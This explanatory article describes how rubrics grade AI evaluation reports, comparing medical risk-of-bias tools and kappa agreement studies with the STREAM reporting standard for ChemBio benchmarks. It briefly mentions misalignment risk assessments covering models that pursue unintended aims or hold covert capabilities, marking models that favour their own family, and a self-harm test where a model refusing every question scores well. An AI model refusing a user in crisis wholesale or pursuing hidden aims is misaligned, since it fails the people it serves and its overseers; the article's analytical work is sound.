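# Grading AI evaluation reports with rubrics, by people and by language models

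## What does it mean to grade an AI evaluation report?

An AI evaluation report describes tests of an AI model and what the testers concluded from them. AI developers, government institutes and independent evaluators publish such reports, often when a new model comes out. A developer usually calls its document a system card or a model card, and one card may hold several separate evaluation reports, such as those on biological weapons, hacking, and whether the model deceives its users. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), a comparison of three such documents, treats them as the public documentation of a developer's safety testing.

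Grading a report means judging it against a written set of criteria, called a rubric, and recording the judgement in a form that other people can check. The grade describes the report or the evaluation behind it, not the model. For example, a developer can write an excellent report about a model that would help someone build a weapon.

### What a report contains

Most reports have five parts, though the order and names vary. The first is a threat or behaviour of interest, such as a novice using a chatbot to grow a pathogen. The second is a test, which may be a set of questions, a simulated task or a trial with human participants. The third is elicitation, the testers' effort to draw out the model's full ability through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. A low score means little if the testers asked each question once in a plain chat window, when a determined user would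 have tried fifty times with a search engine. The fourth is the result, and the fifth is the developer's interpretation of what it means for the level of risk and the decision to release. Open-ended evaluations, such as red-teaming by experts who probe a model without a fixed list of tasks, fit this outline less well because they may not produce a score.

One example of the material to be graded is the biology section of the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a model that the US company Anthropic released in November 2026. The section reports results in some detail, but the step from results to interpretation is hard to follow. Participants worked with the model on one of two scenarios. Of the 16 who had the scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 told Anthropic that they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that people without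 the model would need 15 working days to reproduce the submissions, compared with 8.4 days for submissions made with an earlier model. No submission to date had scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the second of its thresholds for biological risk. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes these results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but complained that readers need to know what higher number would have triggered the threshold.

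Other reports look more like an argument than a list of tests. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), the section on misalignment (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) starts with a threat model, followed by eight numbered claims, a list of limitations and an overall assessment of risk. The section uses test results to support individual claims, such as the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

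### Who relies on it

Developers also read evaluation reports. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026), a set of recommendations, begins with the company's own reliance on safety evaluations to help decide whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards to ship with it and what the next round of safety training should address. But the company writes that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it", and that good evals are hard to build.

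Readers outside the company are more varied. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), lists policymakers, regulators, firms that deploy AI and individual consumers, all of whom use evaluation reports to compare systems and assess risks. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) add that governments need the evidence to avoid both too much caution and too little, and that the stakes are highest when a developer releases a model's weights for anyone to download, because it often cannot reverse the release. Few of these readers can rerun the tests, since the developer may have used a private version of the model or questions too dangerous to publish, so the report is most of the evidence they have.

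The quality of that evidence has become a public question. Evaluators interviewed for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (late September 2026) said that no standards exist for what their reports should include or leave out. "Transparency is quite poor overall right now," said Conrad Stosz, chair of an industry group called AI Evaluator Forum. That same week, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included a promise to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, so there will probably be more such reports.

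Even specialists sometimes have only the report to work from. In October 2026 three researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published a review of the misalignment section in Anthropic's Risk Report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They used only the company's internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but the reviewers state that it redacted nothing and that their conclusions did not change. Five days earlier, Anthropic had announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was starting to get access like an employee's. Its reason was that some safety information cannot be made public because it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

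Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators inside a company should use their access to verify or falsify the developer's safety claims. Someone who grades a published report cannot do that. They can notice when a developer gives no reason for a claim, or a bad one, but they have to take the developer's word for what happened in the test.

### The parts of a rubric

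A criterion is one question or requirement in a rubric, and the grader judges each one separately. A domain is a group of criteria about one aspect of an evaluation, such as elicitation or baselines (the scores of people or other systems used for comparison). A domain judgement is the rating a grader gives to one domain. An overall rating is the single grade for the whole report or for one result in it. An aggregation rule is a fixed rule that turns criterion answers into domain judgements, or domain judgements into an overall rating.

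An invented case shows the parts at work. A developer reports that its model answered 61 of 100 questions correctly on a benchmark about laboratory work with viruses, and concludes that the model would give a novice little help in making a biological weapon. The rubric has an elicitation domain with two criteria:

1. Does the developer name the model version and list the safeguards that were active during the test?
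2. Did the testers give the model the tools and repeated attempts that a determined user would have?

The developer names the version and notes that the testers had switched the safeguards off, so the answer to criterion 1 is yes. The testers allowed one attempt per question and no web search, so the answer to criterion 2 is no. Under this rubric's aggregation rule, two yeses make "low risk", one makes "some concerns" and none makes "high risk", so the domain judgement is "some concerns". If the grader rated the baselines domain "low risk" and the rubric sets the overall rating to that of the weakest domain, the overall rating is also "some concerns".

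These labels come from medical reviews, where "risk" means risk of bias, the risk that a flaw in how researchers ran a study moved its result away from the truth. A "high risk" rating for a biology evaluation is a warning about the evaluation, and the model itself may be quite safe.

### Three things a grade can measure

The two criteria in the example belong to the same domain and count equally, but criterion 1 is about what the developer disclosed, while criterion 2 is about what the testers did. The grader has not yet looked at the developer's conclusion, which is the part most readers care about.

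Reporting completeness is the extent to which a report contains the information a reader needs. ISED's minimum is a fair summary of that information: the purpose of the evaluation, the method, the model and its settings, the uncertainty and limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. Completeness is the easiest of the three to judge from a document, and the gaps can be very large. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compared roughly 102,000 published benchmark results, for 5,816 models, with a list of what should accompany a result. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. The median benchmark had documentation for 10.7% of the items on the list. Those figures cover AI benchmarks of every kind, so they are only indirect evidence about safety reports in system cards.

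A method is sound if the test could have produced a trustworthy answer. Full disclosure does not guarantee soundness, as one case in the NPR story shows. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, examined OpenAI's Astra model before its release and filled in a disclosure under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions in which evaluators work. According to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio had agreed to five, got four, and narrowed the scope of its assessment. Disclosing this would earn SecureBio credit for completeness, but the short time and narrower scope would lower the evaluation's grade for soundness.

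A method can also be unsound because the testers measured the wrong thing. *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, by Ryan, reports Anthropic's example of tests on suicide and self-harm. If the metric is the share of questions that the model refuses, a model that refuses all of them gets an excellent score, even though it turns away a user in crisis without pointing them to human help. That test would be a poor measure of safety even if the developer documented every detail of it.

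Support for the conclusion is whether the results, if sound, justify the developer's claims. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) draws on her training as a biochemist to ask what an experiment measured and which claims that supports. Her biology example is a test in which models look for errors planted in published laboratory protocols. A high score is good evidence that a model can find planted errors, but not direct evidence that it can help a person whose experiment has failed, although the two abilities may well overlap. Batalis does not regard this as a criticism of the test, since a well-designed and well-run test can still leave the larger claim open.

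Some failures of support are statistical. ISED gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of scores to expect if one repeated the test with similar questions, runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87 may be no better. The same calculation gives a range of about 51% to 70% for the score of 61 in the invented report. A narrower interval would not fix that report, because nothing in it connects a score of 51, 61 or 70 with how much a novice could achieve. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* makes the same criticism of real reports, saying that the companies usually do not explain why they think their results, which often look strong, indicate safety.

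It matters whether a grade measures the completeness of the report, the soundness of the test or the support for the conclusion, because the remedies differ. A developer can fix an incomplete report by adding a paragraph. An unsound test has to be replaced, and an unsupported conclusion needs more evidence or has to be made more modest. McCaslin and colleagues say that their standard addresses the quality of reporting, not the quality of the evaluations or the risk interpretations. Many readers of a single overall rating will not know to look for such a notice.

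The three are not fully independent either. If a developer leaves out how many attempts the model had, readers can't tell from the report whether the elicitation was good. The rubric therefore needs a rule for missing information. If graders must count it as a "no", a careful evaluation that is poorly reported gets the same grade as a careless evaluation. If they may answer "no information", the grade is more accurate, but a developer with something to hide does better by omitting it than by disclosing it.

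### Grading a report and grading an answer

Most work on "language models as graders" is about grading a model's responses rather than evaluation reports. In an ordinary evaluation, testers give a model a set of tasks and judge its responses against defined criteria. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes the company's own tests for known failures this way. When there are thousands of responses to mark, testers often use another language model to mark them. Each grade is a judgement of the model that produced the response.

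Here, an LLM grader is a large language model that applies a rubric to an evaluation report. The report's named authors are people, and the grade describes their work. Research on grading AI systems' answers uses similar vocabulary for a different task. *DEER* (2025), for example, has a rubric for grading expert reports, with 7 dimensions, 25 sub-dimensions, 46 criteria and 101 scoring items. AI agents write those reports as a test of how well they do research, so *DEER* belongs with the grading of answers.

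Both tasks can occur in one evaluation. Suppose testers use a language model to count how often another model refuses harmful requests. ISED warns that such a judge may systematically misclassify responses and skew the count in one direction, and Anthropic recommends checking AI graders against human experts. After the testers write up their results, an LLM grader reads the report to see whether they made that check, but it doesn't see the refusals themselves.

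Skill at marking answers probably carries over only in part to grading reports. An answer is usually short, and the marker often has a correct answer to compare it with. The misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report is nearly 60 pages long, excluding its appendix, and has no answer key. Many criteria also depend on whether a report includes certain information, and a grader can answer "no" only after looking everywhere that information might be. Evidence that language models mark answers consistently is therefore indirect evidence about how they would grade a report.

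Developers have already begun to use models to review their reports. The same section of the Risk Report includes a part headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment", written by Anthropic's own model, and Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed that section externally. When two reviewers of the same text disagree, it is very hard to tell whether they applied different standards or read the same passage differently unless they both answered a fixed set of questions.

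## How does rating by domains work in medicine, and do people apply it consistently?

Medical researchers have graded reports against fixed questions for decades, mostly in systematic reviews. In a systematic review, a team collects all the studies it can find on one question, such as whether a drug prevents blood clots, and often pools their results into one estimate (a meta-analysis). Badly run trials can distort the pooled estimate, so the team grades each trial. Researchers have also measured how often people who grade the same trial agree. That evidence is only indirect for AI evaluation reports. A medical trial usually compares two groups on one main outcome and reports a number for the difference between them. System cards are much less uniform, so people grading AI reports could well agree less often.

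### Why medicine moved away from adding up points

Many early instruments were scales. The grader awarded points for each good feature of a trial and added them up, so a trial might score 7 out of 10 for "quality". Such a total lets a minor strength make up for a serious flaw. It also mixes different things. For example, a trial can earn a point because its authors calculated in advance how many patients they needed, which is good practice but does not protect the result from bias.

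In 1999 Peter Jüni and colleagues showed that the choice of quality scale can change a review's conclusion. They took 17 trials that compared a newer form of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots after surgery, with the standard form. They scored the trials on 25 published scales, and for each scale they pooled the results of the high-quality and low-quality trials separately. A relative risk below 1 meant fewer clots with the newer drug. On six of the scales, the high-quality trials had relative risks close to 1, while the low-quality trials favoured the newer drug. A reviewer who used one of those scales would have concluded that the drug's advantage came from poor research. But on at least one other scale the low-quality trials had a relative risk of 1.13, and the high-quality trials had 0.90 or lower on every scale, so on that scale it was the high-quality trials that favoured the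 newer drug.

The total scores had no significant association with the size of the drug's effect, but when Jüni and colleagues looked at three features separately, one was significantly associated with it. Trials in which outcome assessors knew who had received which drug exaggerated the benefit by 35% on average, although the confidence interval ran from 1% to 57%. Jüni and colleagues recommended that reviewers assess the relevant features one by one. Assendelft, Koes and colleagues (2000), who had developed one of the 25 scales, objected in a letter, *Scoring the quality of clinical trials*, that the comparison used a list they had published in 1991 and had since changed. That is a fair complaint about their own scale, but reviewers who choose an existing scale still face the problem that different scales can lead to opposite conclusions about the same trials.

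### The five domains of RoB 2

In 2008 Cochrane, an international organisation that produces systematic reviews, introduced a tool that had graders assess risk of bias instead of "quality" and rate each domain separately. It became the most widely used tool for assessing randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets which treatment. But graders found some domains confusing, often answered "unclear", and agreed with each other only moderately. *RoB 2* (Sterne, Savović and colleagues, 2019) revised the tool, partly to improve agreement.

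RoB 2 has five domains, and graders must use all of them and may not add others:

1. Randomisation: did chance really decide who went into which group, and could anyone foresee or influence the next assignment?
2. Deviations from the intended treatment: did people depart from the plan because they were in a trial, and did the researchers analyse participants in the groups to which chance had assigned them?
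3. Missing outcome data: did participants drop out in a way that could change the result?
4. Measurement of the outcome: was the method suitable, the same for both groups, and safe from the influence of knowing who got what?
5. Selection of the reported result: did the researchers choose this number from several because it looked good?

Sterne and colleagues did not make a trial's funding source one of their five domains, even though studies have linked it to trial results. They reason that funding can distort a result only through one of those domains, for example by leading researchers to report the most favorable analysis. Anyone who writes a rubric for AI evaluations also has to decide whether to rate conflicts of interest separately, because developers often test their own models.

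Each domain has three to seven signalling questions, with 22 in total in the usual version. The questions are meant to be reasonably factual. The grader can answer "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information", and some questions apply only after a particular answer to an earlier one. "Yes" and "probably yes" have the same effect on the rating. A flowchart for each domain converts the answers into a proposed judgement of "low risk of bias", "some concerns" or "high risk of bias". The grader can override the proposal but has to give a reason.

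The tool also has rules for missing information, which *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2024) sets out in Cochrane's handbook. If a question looks for signs of a problem, "no information" counts as no sign of one. If it asks about something that any report should include, such as how many participants dropped out, missing information counts against the trial. Graders may also use what they know about the researchers. If an experienced trials unit ran a large trial for a regulator and omitted the details of randomisation, an answer of "probably yes" may be reasonable. This is sensible in medicine, where such units follow well-known procedures, but it would be riskier for AI developers, whose testing practices vary and are often private.

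### One trial, graded twice

Suppose researchers recruit 200 people over 70 who sleep badly and randomly assign 100 to a supervised exercise programme and 100 to an advice leaflet. After 12 weeks, the exercise group scores 9 points better on a 0–100 sleep questionnaire. Before answering any questions, the grader records that this is the result being assessed and that the effect of interest is the effect of being assigned to the programme, whether or not people attend. RoB 2 has a separate version of the second domain for the effect of attending. The answers in this invented example follow the short guide to the tool, *Revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, by Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2019).

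The randomisation domain is at low risk of bias because a computer generated the random sequence and a central office released each assignment only after the participant had enrolled. The exercise group is slightly younger on average, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

Participants and staff knew who was in which group, because an exercise class can't be disguised, so the grader answers "yes" to the first two questions in the second domain. The grader then has to judge whether anyone departed from the plan because of the trial itself. Some people stopped going to the classes, but people also drop out of ordinary exercise classes, so the grader answers "probably no" and skips the next two questions. The researchers analysed everyone who returned a questionnaire as part of their randomly assigned group, which the guide accepts. The domain is therefore rated at low risk.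 Many users of the older tool would have marked the trial down here because it was not blinded.

Only 176 of the 200 participants (88%) returned the questionnaire. According to the guide, 95% will often be enough for an outcome measured on a scale. The researchers did not check whether the missing answers could have changed the result. People who were still sleeping badly might have been less willing to reply, so the missing data could depend on how well people slept. The last question is whether this is likely. The grader answers "probably no" because twelve people are missing from each group and there is no other sign of a problem. The flowchart therefore gives "some concerns", since such a link is possible, rather than the "high risk" it gives when the link is likely.

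For the fourth domain, both groups filled in a standard questionnaire at the same time. Participants count as the assessors of a self-reported outcome, and these participants knew their group, which could have influenced their answers. The grader then judges whether it was likely to. Under the guide, graders should consider whether people held strong beliefs about the treatment, and the example given is patients' own reports of symptoms in homeopathy trials. Grader A thinks few people have strong beliefs about exercise and sleep, and answers "probably no", which leads to a rating of "some concerns". Grader B notices that the recruitment poster promised better sleep, and answers "probably yes", which leads to "high risk".

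The fifth domain is simple to rate. The risk is low because the researchers had published a plan that named this questionnaire, this date and this analysis before they saw any results.

The overall judgement is normally the worst judgement in any domain, so A arrives at "some concerns" and B at "high risk", even though they read the same report and differed on only one question out of 22. A could also have arrived at "high risk", because the rule lets graders choose it when several domains have "some concerns" that together substantially lower confidence in the result. The rule sets no numerical threshold for either "several" or "substantially".

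For a second result in the same trial, the researchers used a national register to count deaths within two years, as they had planned. The register covers all 200 people, and knowing who exercised does not affect whether a death is recorded.

| Domain | Sleep at 12 weeks, grader A | Sleep at 12 weeks, grader B | Deaths within two years, both graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | Low | Low | Low |
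| Deviations from intended treatment | Low | Low | Low |
| Missing outcome data | Some concerns | Some concerns | Low |
| Measurement of the outcome | Some concerns | High | Low |
| Selection of the reported result | Low | Low | Low |
| Overall | Some concerns | High | Low |

A single rating for the whole trial would be wrong about at least one of these results. Even the same outcome can get different ratings at different times. Cochrane gives the example of a trial whose result for deaths is at low risk of bias at the end of treatment but may be at high risk at two years. Reviewers often miss this. Minozzi et al. (2022) examined 208 published reviews and could check 137 of them. Of those, 69% had applied RoB 2 to results as intended, but the figure fell to 29% among reviews with more than one primary outcome. The same applies to system cards, which may contain a careful hacking test and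 a careless biology test.

Cochrane (2019) also discourages graders from stopping once they rate one domain "high", even though that settles the default overall rating. Someone planning the next trial needs to know about all the flaws, and a reader may disagree with the grader about which ones matter.

### Two other ways to reach a rating

RoB 2 treats a "high risk" judgement as equally serious in every domain, whereas AMSTAR 2, a tool for grading systematic reviews rather than single trials, treats seven of its 16 items as critical by default. *Clinical and Radiographic Outcomes of Calcium-Silicate-Based Materials in Primary-Tooth Pulpotomy*, a dental review that used AMSTAR 2, lists the critical items, which include whether the reviewers wrote a protocol in advance, searched thoroughly, and took the risk of bias into account when they interpreted their findings.

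The overall rating expresses confidence in the review's results. *Poststroke eHealth Technologies–Based Rehabilitation for Upper Limb Recovery* gives the rule as follows:

- High: no weakness, or one that is not critical.
- Moderate: more than one weakness, none of them critical.
- Low: one critical flaw.
- Critically low: more than one critical flaw.

A review that satisfies 14 items but fails two critical ones is therefore rated "critically low", while a review that satisfies only 13 but has three non-critical weaknesses is rated "moderate". A summed score would rank the first review higher. The drawback of rating by domains is that someone has to decide in advance which items are critical, and that decision can determine the grade.

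GRADE, which panels use when they write medical guidelines, rates the evidence on one outcome from all the relevant studies together. The rating is one of four levels of certainty, from high to very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. The panel then lowers the rating for any of five reasons: risk of bias, conflicting results, evidence that only indirectly addresses the question, imprecise estimates, and signs that researchers left some results unpublished. The panel can also raise the rating, mainly for observational studies, for instance when the effect is very large or grows with the dose.

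RoB 2 ratings feed into only the first of those five reasons, which limits what a good rating means. By design, the tool covers whether the sleep questionnaire was a suitable way to measure sleep, but not whether sleep was a sensible thing to measure. In the terms used earlier for AI evaluation reports, RoB 2 assesses whether the method is sound, while GRADE comes closer to assessing whether the evidence supports the conclusion. The planted-error test that Batalis discusses would get a good rating on a tool like RoB 2, but a GRADE panel could rate it down for indirectness.

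### Measuring agreement with kappa

The disagreement between graders A and B would matter little if it were rare. The simplest check is to count how often two graders give the same grade, but some of that agreement would happen by chance, which Cohen's kappa corrects for.

Suppose two graders each pass or fail the same 50 reports:

| | Second grader passes | Second grader fails |
|---|---|---|
| First grader passes | 20 | 10 |
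| First grader fails | 5 | 15 |

They agree on 20 + 15 = 35 reports, so the observed agreement is 35/50 = 0.70. The first grader passes 30 reports, or 60%, and the second passes 25, or 50%. If they had handed out grades at those rates without reading anything, both would have passed a report 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30 of the time and both would have failed it 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20 of the time. The agreement expected by chance is therefore 0.50. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the graders actually achieved:

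kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means the graders agreed less often than chance would predict. Values from 0.01 to 0.20 are commonly called "slight" agreement, up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and above that "almost perfect". These labels are only a convention, and these graders, with a kappa of 0.40, still disagreed on three reports in ten.

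Kappa can also be low when graders agree nearly all the time. Suppose that both graders now pass 45 of the 50 reports, the first alone passes 3, the second alone passes 2, and they both fail none. They agree on 90% of the reports, which looks much better than 70%. But the first passes 96% of reports and the second 94%, so they would agree on about 90.5% by chance alone, and kappa is about −0.05. The graders disagreed on all five reports that either of them failed. If almost every report gets the same grade, there are too few exceptions to show whether graders can recognise one. A kappa for AI evaluation reports would be hard to interpret without the raw agreement and the number of reports that received each grade, especially if nearly all the reports failed the same criterion.

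### How far graders of medical trials agree

Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2020), in *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, tested the tool soon after its release. Four people with medium to high expertise in this kind of grading independently rated the main outcome of 70 randomly chosen trials. They had Cochrane's guidance and agreed in advance which outcome and which kind of effect to assess, but they did not practise together first. The researchers used Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that works for more than two raters.

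For the overall rating, kappa was 0.16, with a confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.24. The domains varied a good deal:

| What the graders rated | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Randomisation | 0.45 |
| Deviations, for the effect of being assigned to a treatment | 0.04 |
| Deviations, for the effect of following the treatment | 0.21 |
| Missing outcome data | 0.22 |
| Selection of the reported result | 0.30 |
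| Overall | 0.16 |

Graders agreed most on randomisation, where they can look for a plain statement such as "a computer generated the sequence". Agreement was close to chance on deviations from the intended treatment, where graders have to imagine what would have happened outside the trial. Agreement on the overall rating was lower than on most of the domains, probably because, with this way of combining domains, a disagreement about the worst domain becomes a disagreement about the overall rating. Some of the figures may also be low because the grades were bunched together, as in the example with 90% agreement.

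The graders had trouble with the tool, including its new terminology and the wording of its questions, and with some of the trials, because they knew too little about the medical subjects. Each rating took 28 minutes on average. Minozzi and colleagues concluded that even people with substantial expertise need intensive training and practice before using the tool.

The older Cochrane tool had shown a similar spread. *Effect of standardized training on the reliability*, a plan for a study of training, cites kappas from 0.13 for selective reporting to 0.74 for random sequence generation. RoB 2's flowcharts were partly meant to solve this problem and do not seem to have done so, although a direct comparison would be unfair because the studies used different graders and different trials.

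Readers of a published review rarely see disagreement between graders. Cochrane recommends that the main text show only the ratings the graders agreed on after discussion, with individual answers in an appendix if at all. If one grader began at "low" and the other at "high", readers may see only a single rating of "some concerns". Disagreement between graders also complicates comparisons with machines. *Human Versus Artificial Intelligence* found limited agreement between ChatGPT-4o and Cochrane reviewers on RoB 2, but the human ratings were a far from perfect standard.

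### What written instructions changed

The obvious remedy is to tell graders in more detail how to answer. Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2) improved*, during a Cochrane review of cannabis for people with multiple sclerosis. Four graders assessed 80 results from 16 trials. They started with five trials and only the standard guidance, and agreed very poorly, with a kappa of −0.15 for the overall rating. *Reliability and applicability of RoB 2*, also by Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues, reports that kappa on the same five trials was −0.24 for measurement of the outcome and 0.30 for randomisation.

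The team then discussed its disagreements and wrote instructions for answering the signalling questions in this review, given its outcomes and the disease. An instruction like this one would have settled the argument between graders A and B: "If participants knew their group and reported their own sleep, answer 'probably yes' to the last question on measurement." The team would have made the judgement once, in advance, instead of leaving each grader to make it for every trial.

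With the instructions, kappa for the overall rating rose to 0.11 on the first five trials and was 0.42 on the other eleven. The second figure is higher but is weaker evidence, because nobody had rated those eleven trials without the instructions. They may have been easier to agree on, and the graders had also had more practice by then. The first figure compares the same trials before and after the instructions. Agreement on them went from worse than chance to slight, even though the graders had already discussed them. With so few trials, either figure could easily have come out differently. The instructions probably helped, but the study cannot show by how much.

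They also took about 40 hours, counting the practice round and the writing. The average time for each trial then fell from 168.5 minutes to 41, so a large review might make up the time. Without such a saving, the work is slow. Crocker et al. (2023) recorded an average of 5 hours and 58 minutes of staff time per study when they used RoB 2 in a review of community-based services.

*Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers* describes a team that applied the older Cochrane tool to trials of physical therapy, using detailed rules. The team rated the concealment of assignments "low risk" only if the trial used a central office, or envelopes that were sequentially numbered, opaque and sealed. If a report on a trial with envelopes did not mention all three safeguards, the rating was "unclear". The team obtained much higher kappas than earlier studies for several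 domains, and suggested that its rules were one reason. But its ratings agreed poorly with those of Cochrane reviewers. A team's own rules can make its ratings consistent without bringing them closer to those of a team that has never seen the rules. Similarly, two organisations could publish grades of AI evaluation reports from the same rubric and still mean different things by "low risk".

The largest gains in agreement come from a study in which two pairs of reviewers graded the same non-randomised studies before and after they received training and a shortened guide written for the topic. They used two tools, ROBINS-I and ROB-NRSE. According to a summary by the GRADE Working Group (2021), agreement between the pairs on the overall rating rose from "poor" to "near perfect" with both tools. In one domain of ROBINS-I, however, agreement between individual reviewers fell from moderate to slight.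 These labels are based on Gwet's AC1, so they should not be compared with the kappas for RoB 2. According to the summary, familiarity with the studies does not explain the gains, because the scores before and after training were poorly correlated. This suggests that the training changed how people graded, but the new grades may not be more accurate, because two pairs who learn from the same guide will also share its mistakes.

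## Which rubrics are applied to AI evaluation reports, and what do they find?

Rubrics for AI evaluation reports are much newer than RoB 2, and most measure how complete the reporting is, not the risk of bias. STREAM ("A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports"), which McCaslin and colleagues published in 2025, is very detailed. Developers can use it as a checklist when they write a report, and outsiders can use it to grade one.

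### What STREAM covers

Version 1 applies to benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. It leaves out expert red-teaming and human uplift studies, in which people attempt a task with and without a model's help. McCaslin and colleagues expect many of the criteria to apply to both, but warn that some may not fit and that meeting the criteria would not be enough. The bacteriophage exercise in the Mythos 5.2 system card, where participants worked with the model, would therefore need a different rubric.

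Graders may count only what is in the model report. If the paper that introduced a benchmark gives scores for human experts and the developer does not repeat them, the report fails the criteria on baselines. This rule is a bit harsh on developers who use well-documented public tests, but it puts all the evidence in one place for the reader and ensures that two graders work from the same text. Developers can leave out dangerous or proprietary details without losing points if they confirm that they gave those details to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party vouches for them.

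The standard grew out of a checklist that Luca Righetti, one of its authors, wrote for reports on tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The three lead authors each drafted their own version, merged the drafts and sent the result to 23 experts in government, civil society, academia and AI companies. To keep developers from complying only superficially, they replaced vague questions about how a test was developed with narrower ones, such as whether someone independent reviewed the answer key. They also wanted independent graders to reach similar conclusions in most cases, so five people tried a near-final draft on two recent model reports, and the authors clarified the wording in response.

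It is hard to know how well this worked because McCaslin and colleagues describe the trial without giving a measure of agreement. RoB 2 was also meant to improve agreement, but graders who tested it soon after its release still agreed only slightly on the overall rating.

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | Criteria | What the report must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The capability and the threat that the test is about; which scores would show that the model has or lacks the capability; an example question and answer |
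| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number of questions; the answer format; where the answer key came from and who checked it; how people or a model marked the answers |
| Elicitation | 3 | The exact model version; the safeguards active during the test; the prompts, tools and number of attempts |
| Model performance | 3 | Average or best scores; their uncertainty and the number of runs; results under other test conditions |
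| Baselines | 5 | Who the human participants were, how they scored and under what conditions; or a reason for having none, and another comparison |
| Interpretation of results | 5 | The conclusion about risk and the evidence for it; what would have changed it; a forecast of near-term performance; how long staff had to consider the results before release; any disagreements |

No evaluation has to meet all 28, because several are alternatives. A multiple-choice test without a human baseline has to meet 19, and a test with written answers, human markers and a human baseline has to meet 23. Graders judge the first five groups separately for each benchmark in the report, and the last group once for the whole report.

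Each criterion has one list of minimum information and another of further information for full credit. A report that contains everything on the minimum list "partially satisfies" the criterion and gets half a point. If it also has all or most of the further information, it "satisfies" the criterion and gets one point. If anything on the minimum list is missing, the report gets no points, even if it has all the further information.

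In the invented report, a model answered 61 of 100 virology questions correctly, and the developer concluded that the model would give a novice little help. To earn half a point on the second criterion under threat relevance, the developer would have to state whether such a score is strong evidence that the model lacks the relevant ability. For a full point, the developer would also have to give the range of scores that would show this, justify it briefly, and state whether the testers chose it before or after running the test. A grader who thinks the threshold is poor or the justification weak still has to award the point, because STREAM grades only what the developer disclosed.

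STREAM assigns points but has no total score, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest showing the grades as a chart. They consider a report's information sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it satisfies every criterion. A report that falls half a point short does not meet this standard, and neither does one that discloses nothing. They kept the "partially satisfied" grade to recognise the difference between such reports.

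STREAM also acknowledges that graders can miss some omissions. Some requirements hold only "where applicable", and an outsider often can't tell whether they apply. For example, a developer who changes the scoring of a public benchmark has to disclose the change. If the developer doesn't, the grader has no reason to think anything is missing and may award the full point.

### Disclosing how the answers were marked

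Six of the 28 criteria are about who marks the model's answers. Three are for human markers and three are for language models used as markers. None of the six applies to multiple-choice tests.

| Criterion | Minimum, for half a point | Also needed for a full point |
|---|---|---|
| Human markers | Their qualifications and affiliations | How many there were and how the testers recruited them |
| Human marking process | The instructions; whether the marking was blind | The number of markers per answer; how they settled disagreements |
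| Agreement between people | Whether agreement was high | A statistic such as Cohen's kappa, or a reason why none is suitable |
| Marking model | Which base model it was | Whether the testers modified it, and how |
| Automated marking process | The instructions, and how the model judged an answer | An example prompt; whether the testers combined several scores, and how |
| Check on the marking model | Whether the testers compared it with human experts, with another model or with neither | A measure of agreement and the share of answers compared; or a reason for not checking |

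The last criterion can give a developer that did no check a higher grade than one that did. Suppose developer A has three virologists mark a sample of the answers, describes their qualifications, and writes that they broadly agreed with the marking model. That meets the minimum but includes no statistic, so A gets half a point. Developer B does no check and writes that no experts were available before the release date. B gets the full point, because STREAM accepts a brief explanation in place of a check. This makes sense as a grade for completeness, since B's readers know that no check was done and why, but most people would put more trust in A's evaluation scores.

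McCaslin and colleagues give a model answer for each criterion. In the one for this check, three microbiologists marked a random 10% of 1,920 responses, and their marks had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the marking model's. Most readers get much less evidence than this, but a rank correlation shows only whether the experts and the model put the answers in a similar order. If the model gave every answer two points more than the experts did, the correlation would be perfect and every score would be wrong. Such errors are a real possibility because marking models can give higher marks to answers from their own model family. A developer could therefore get full marks on this criterion without showing readers whether the marking was too generous.

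### Three reports from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Tom Reed, Tegan McCaslin and Luca Righetti applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose reports that were among the most detailed, and some other companies had published too little about their tests to be worth comparing.

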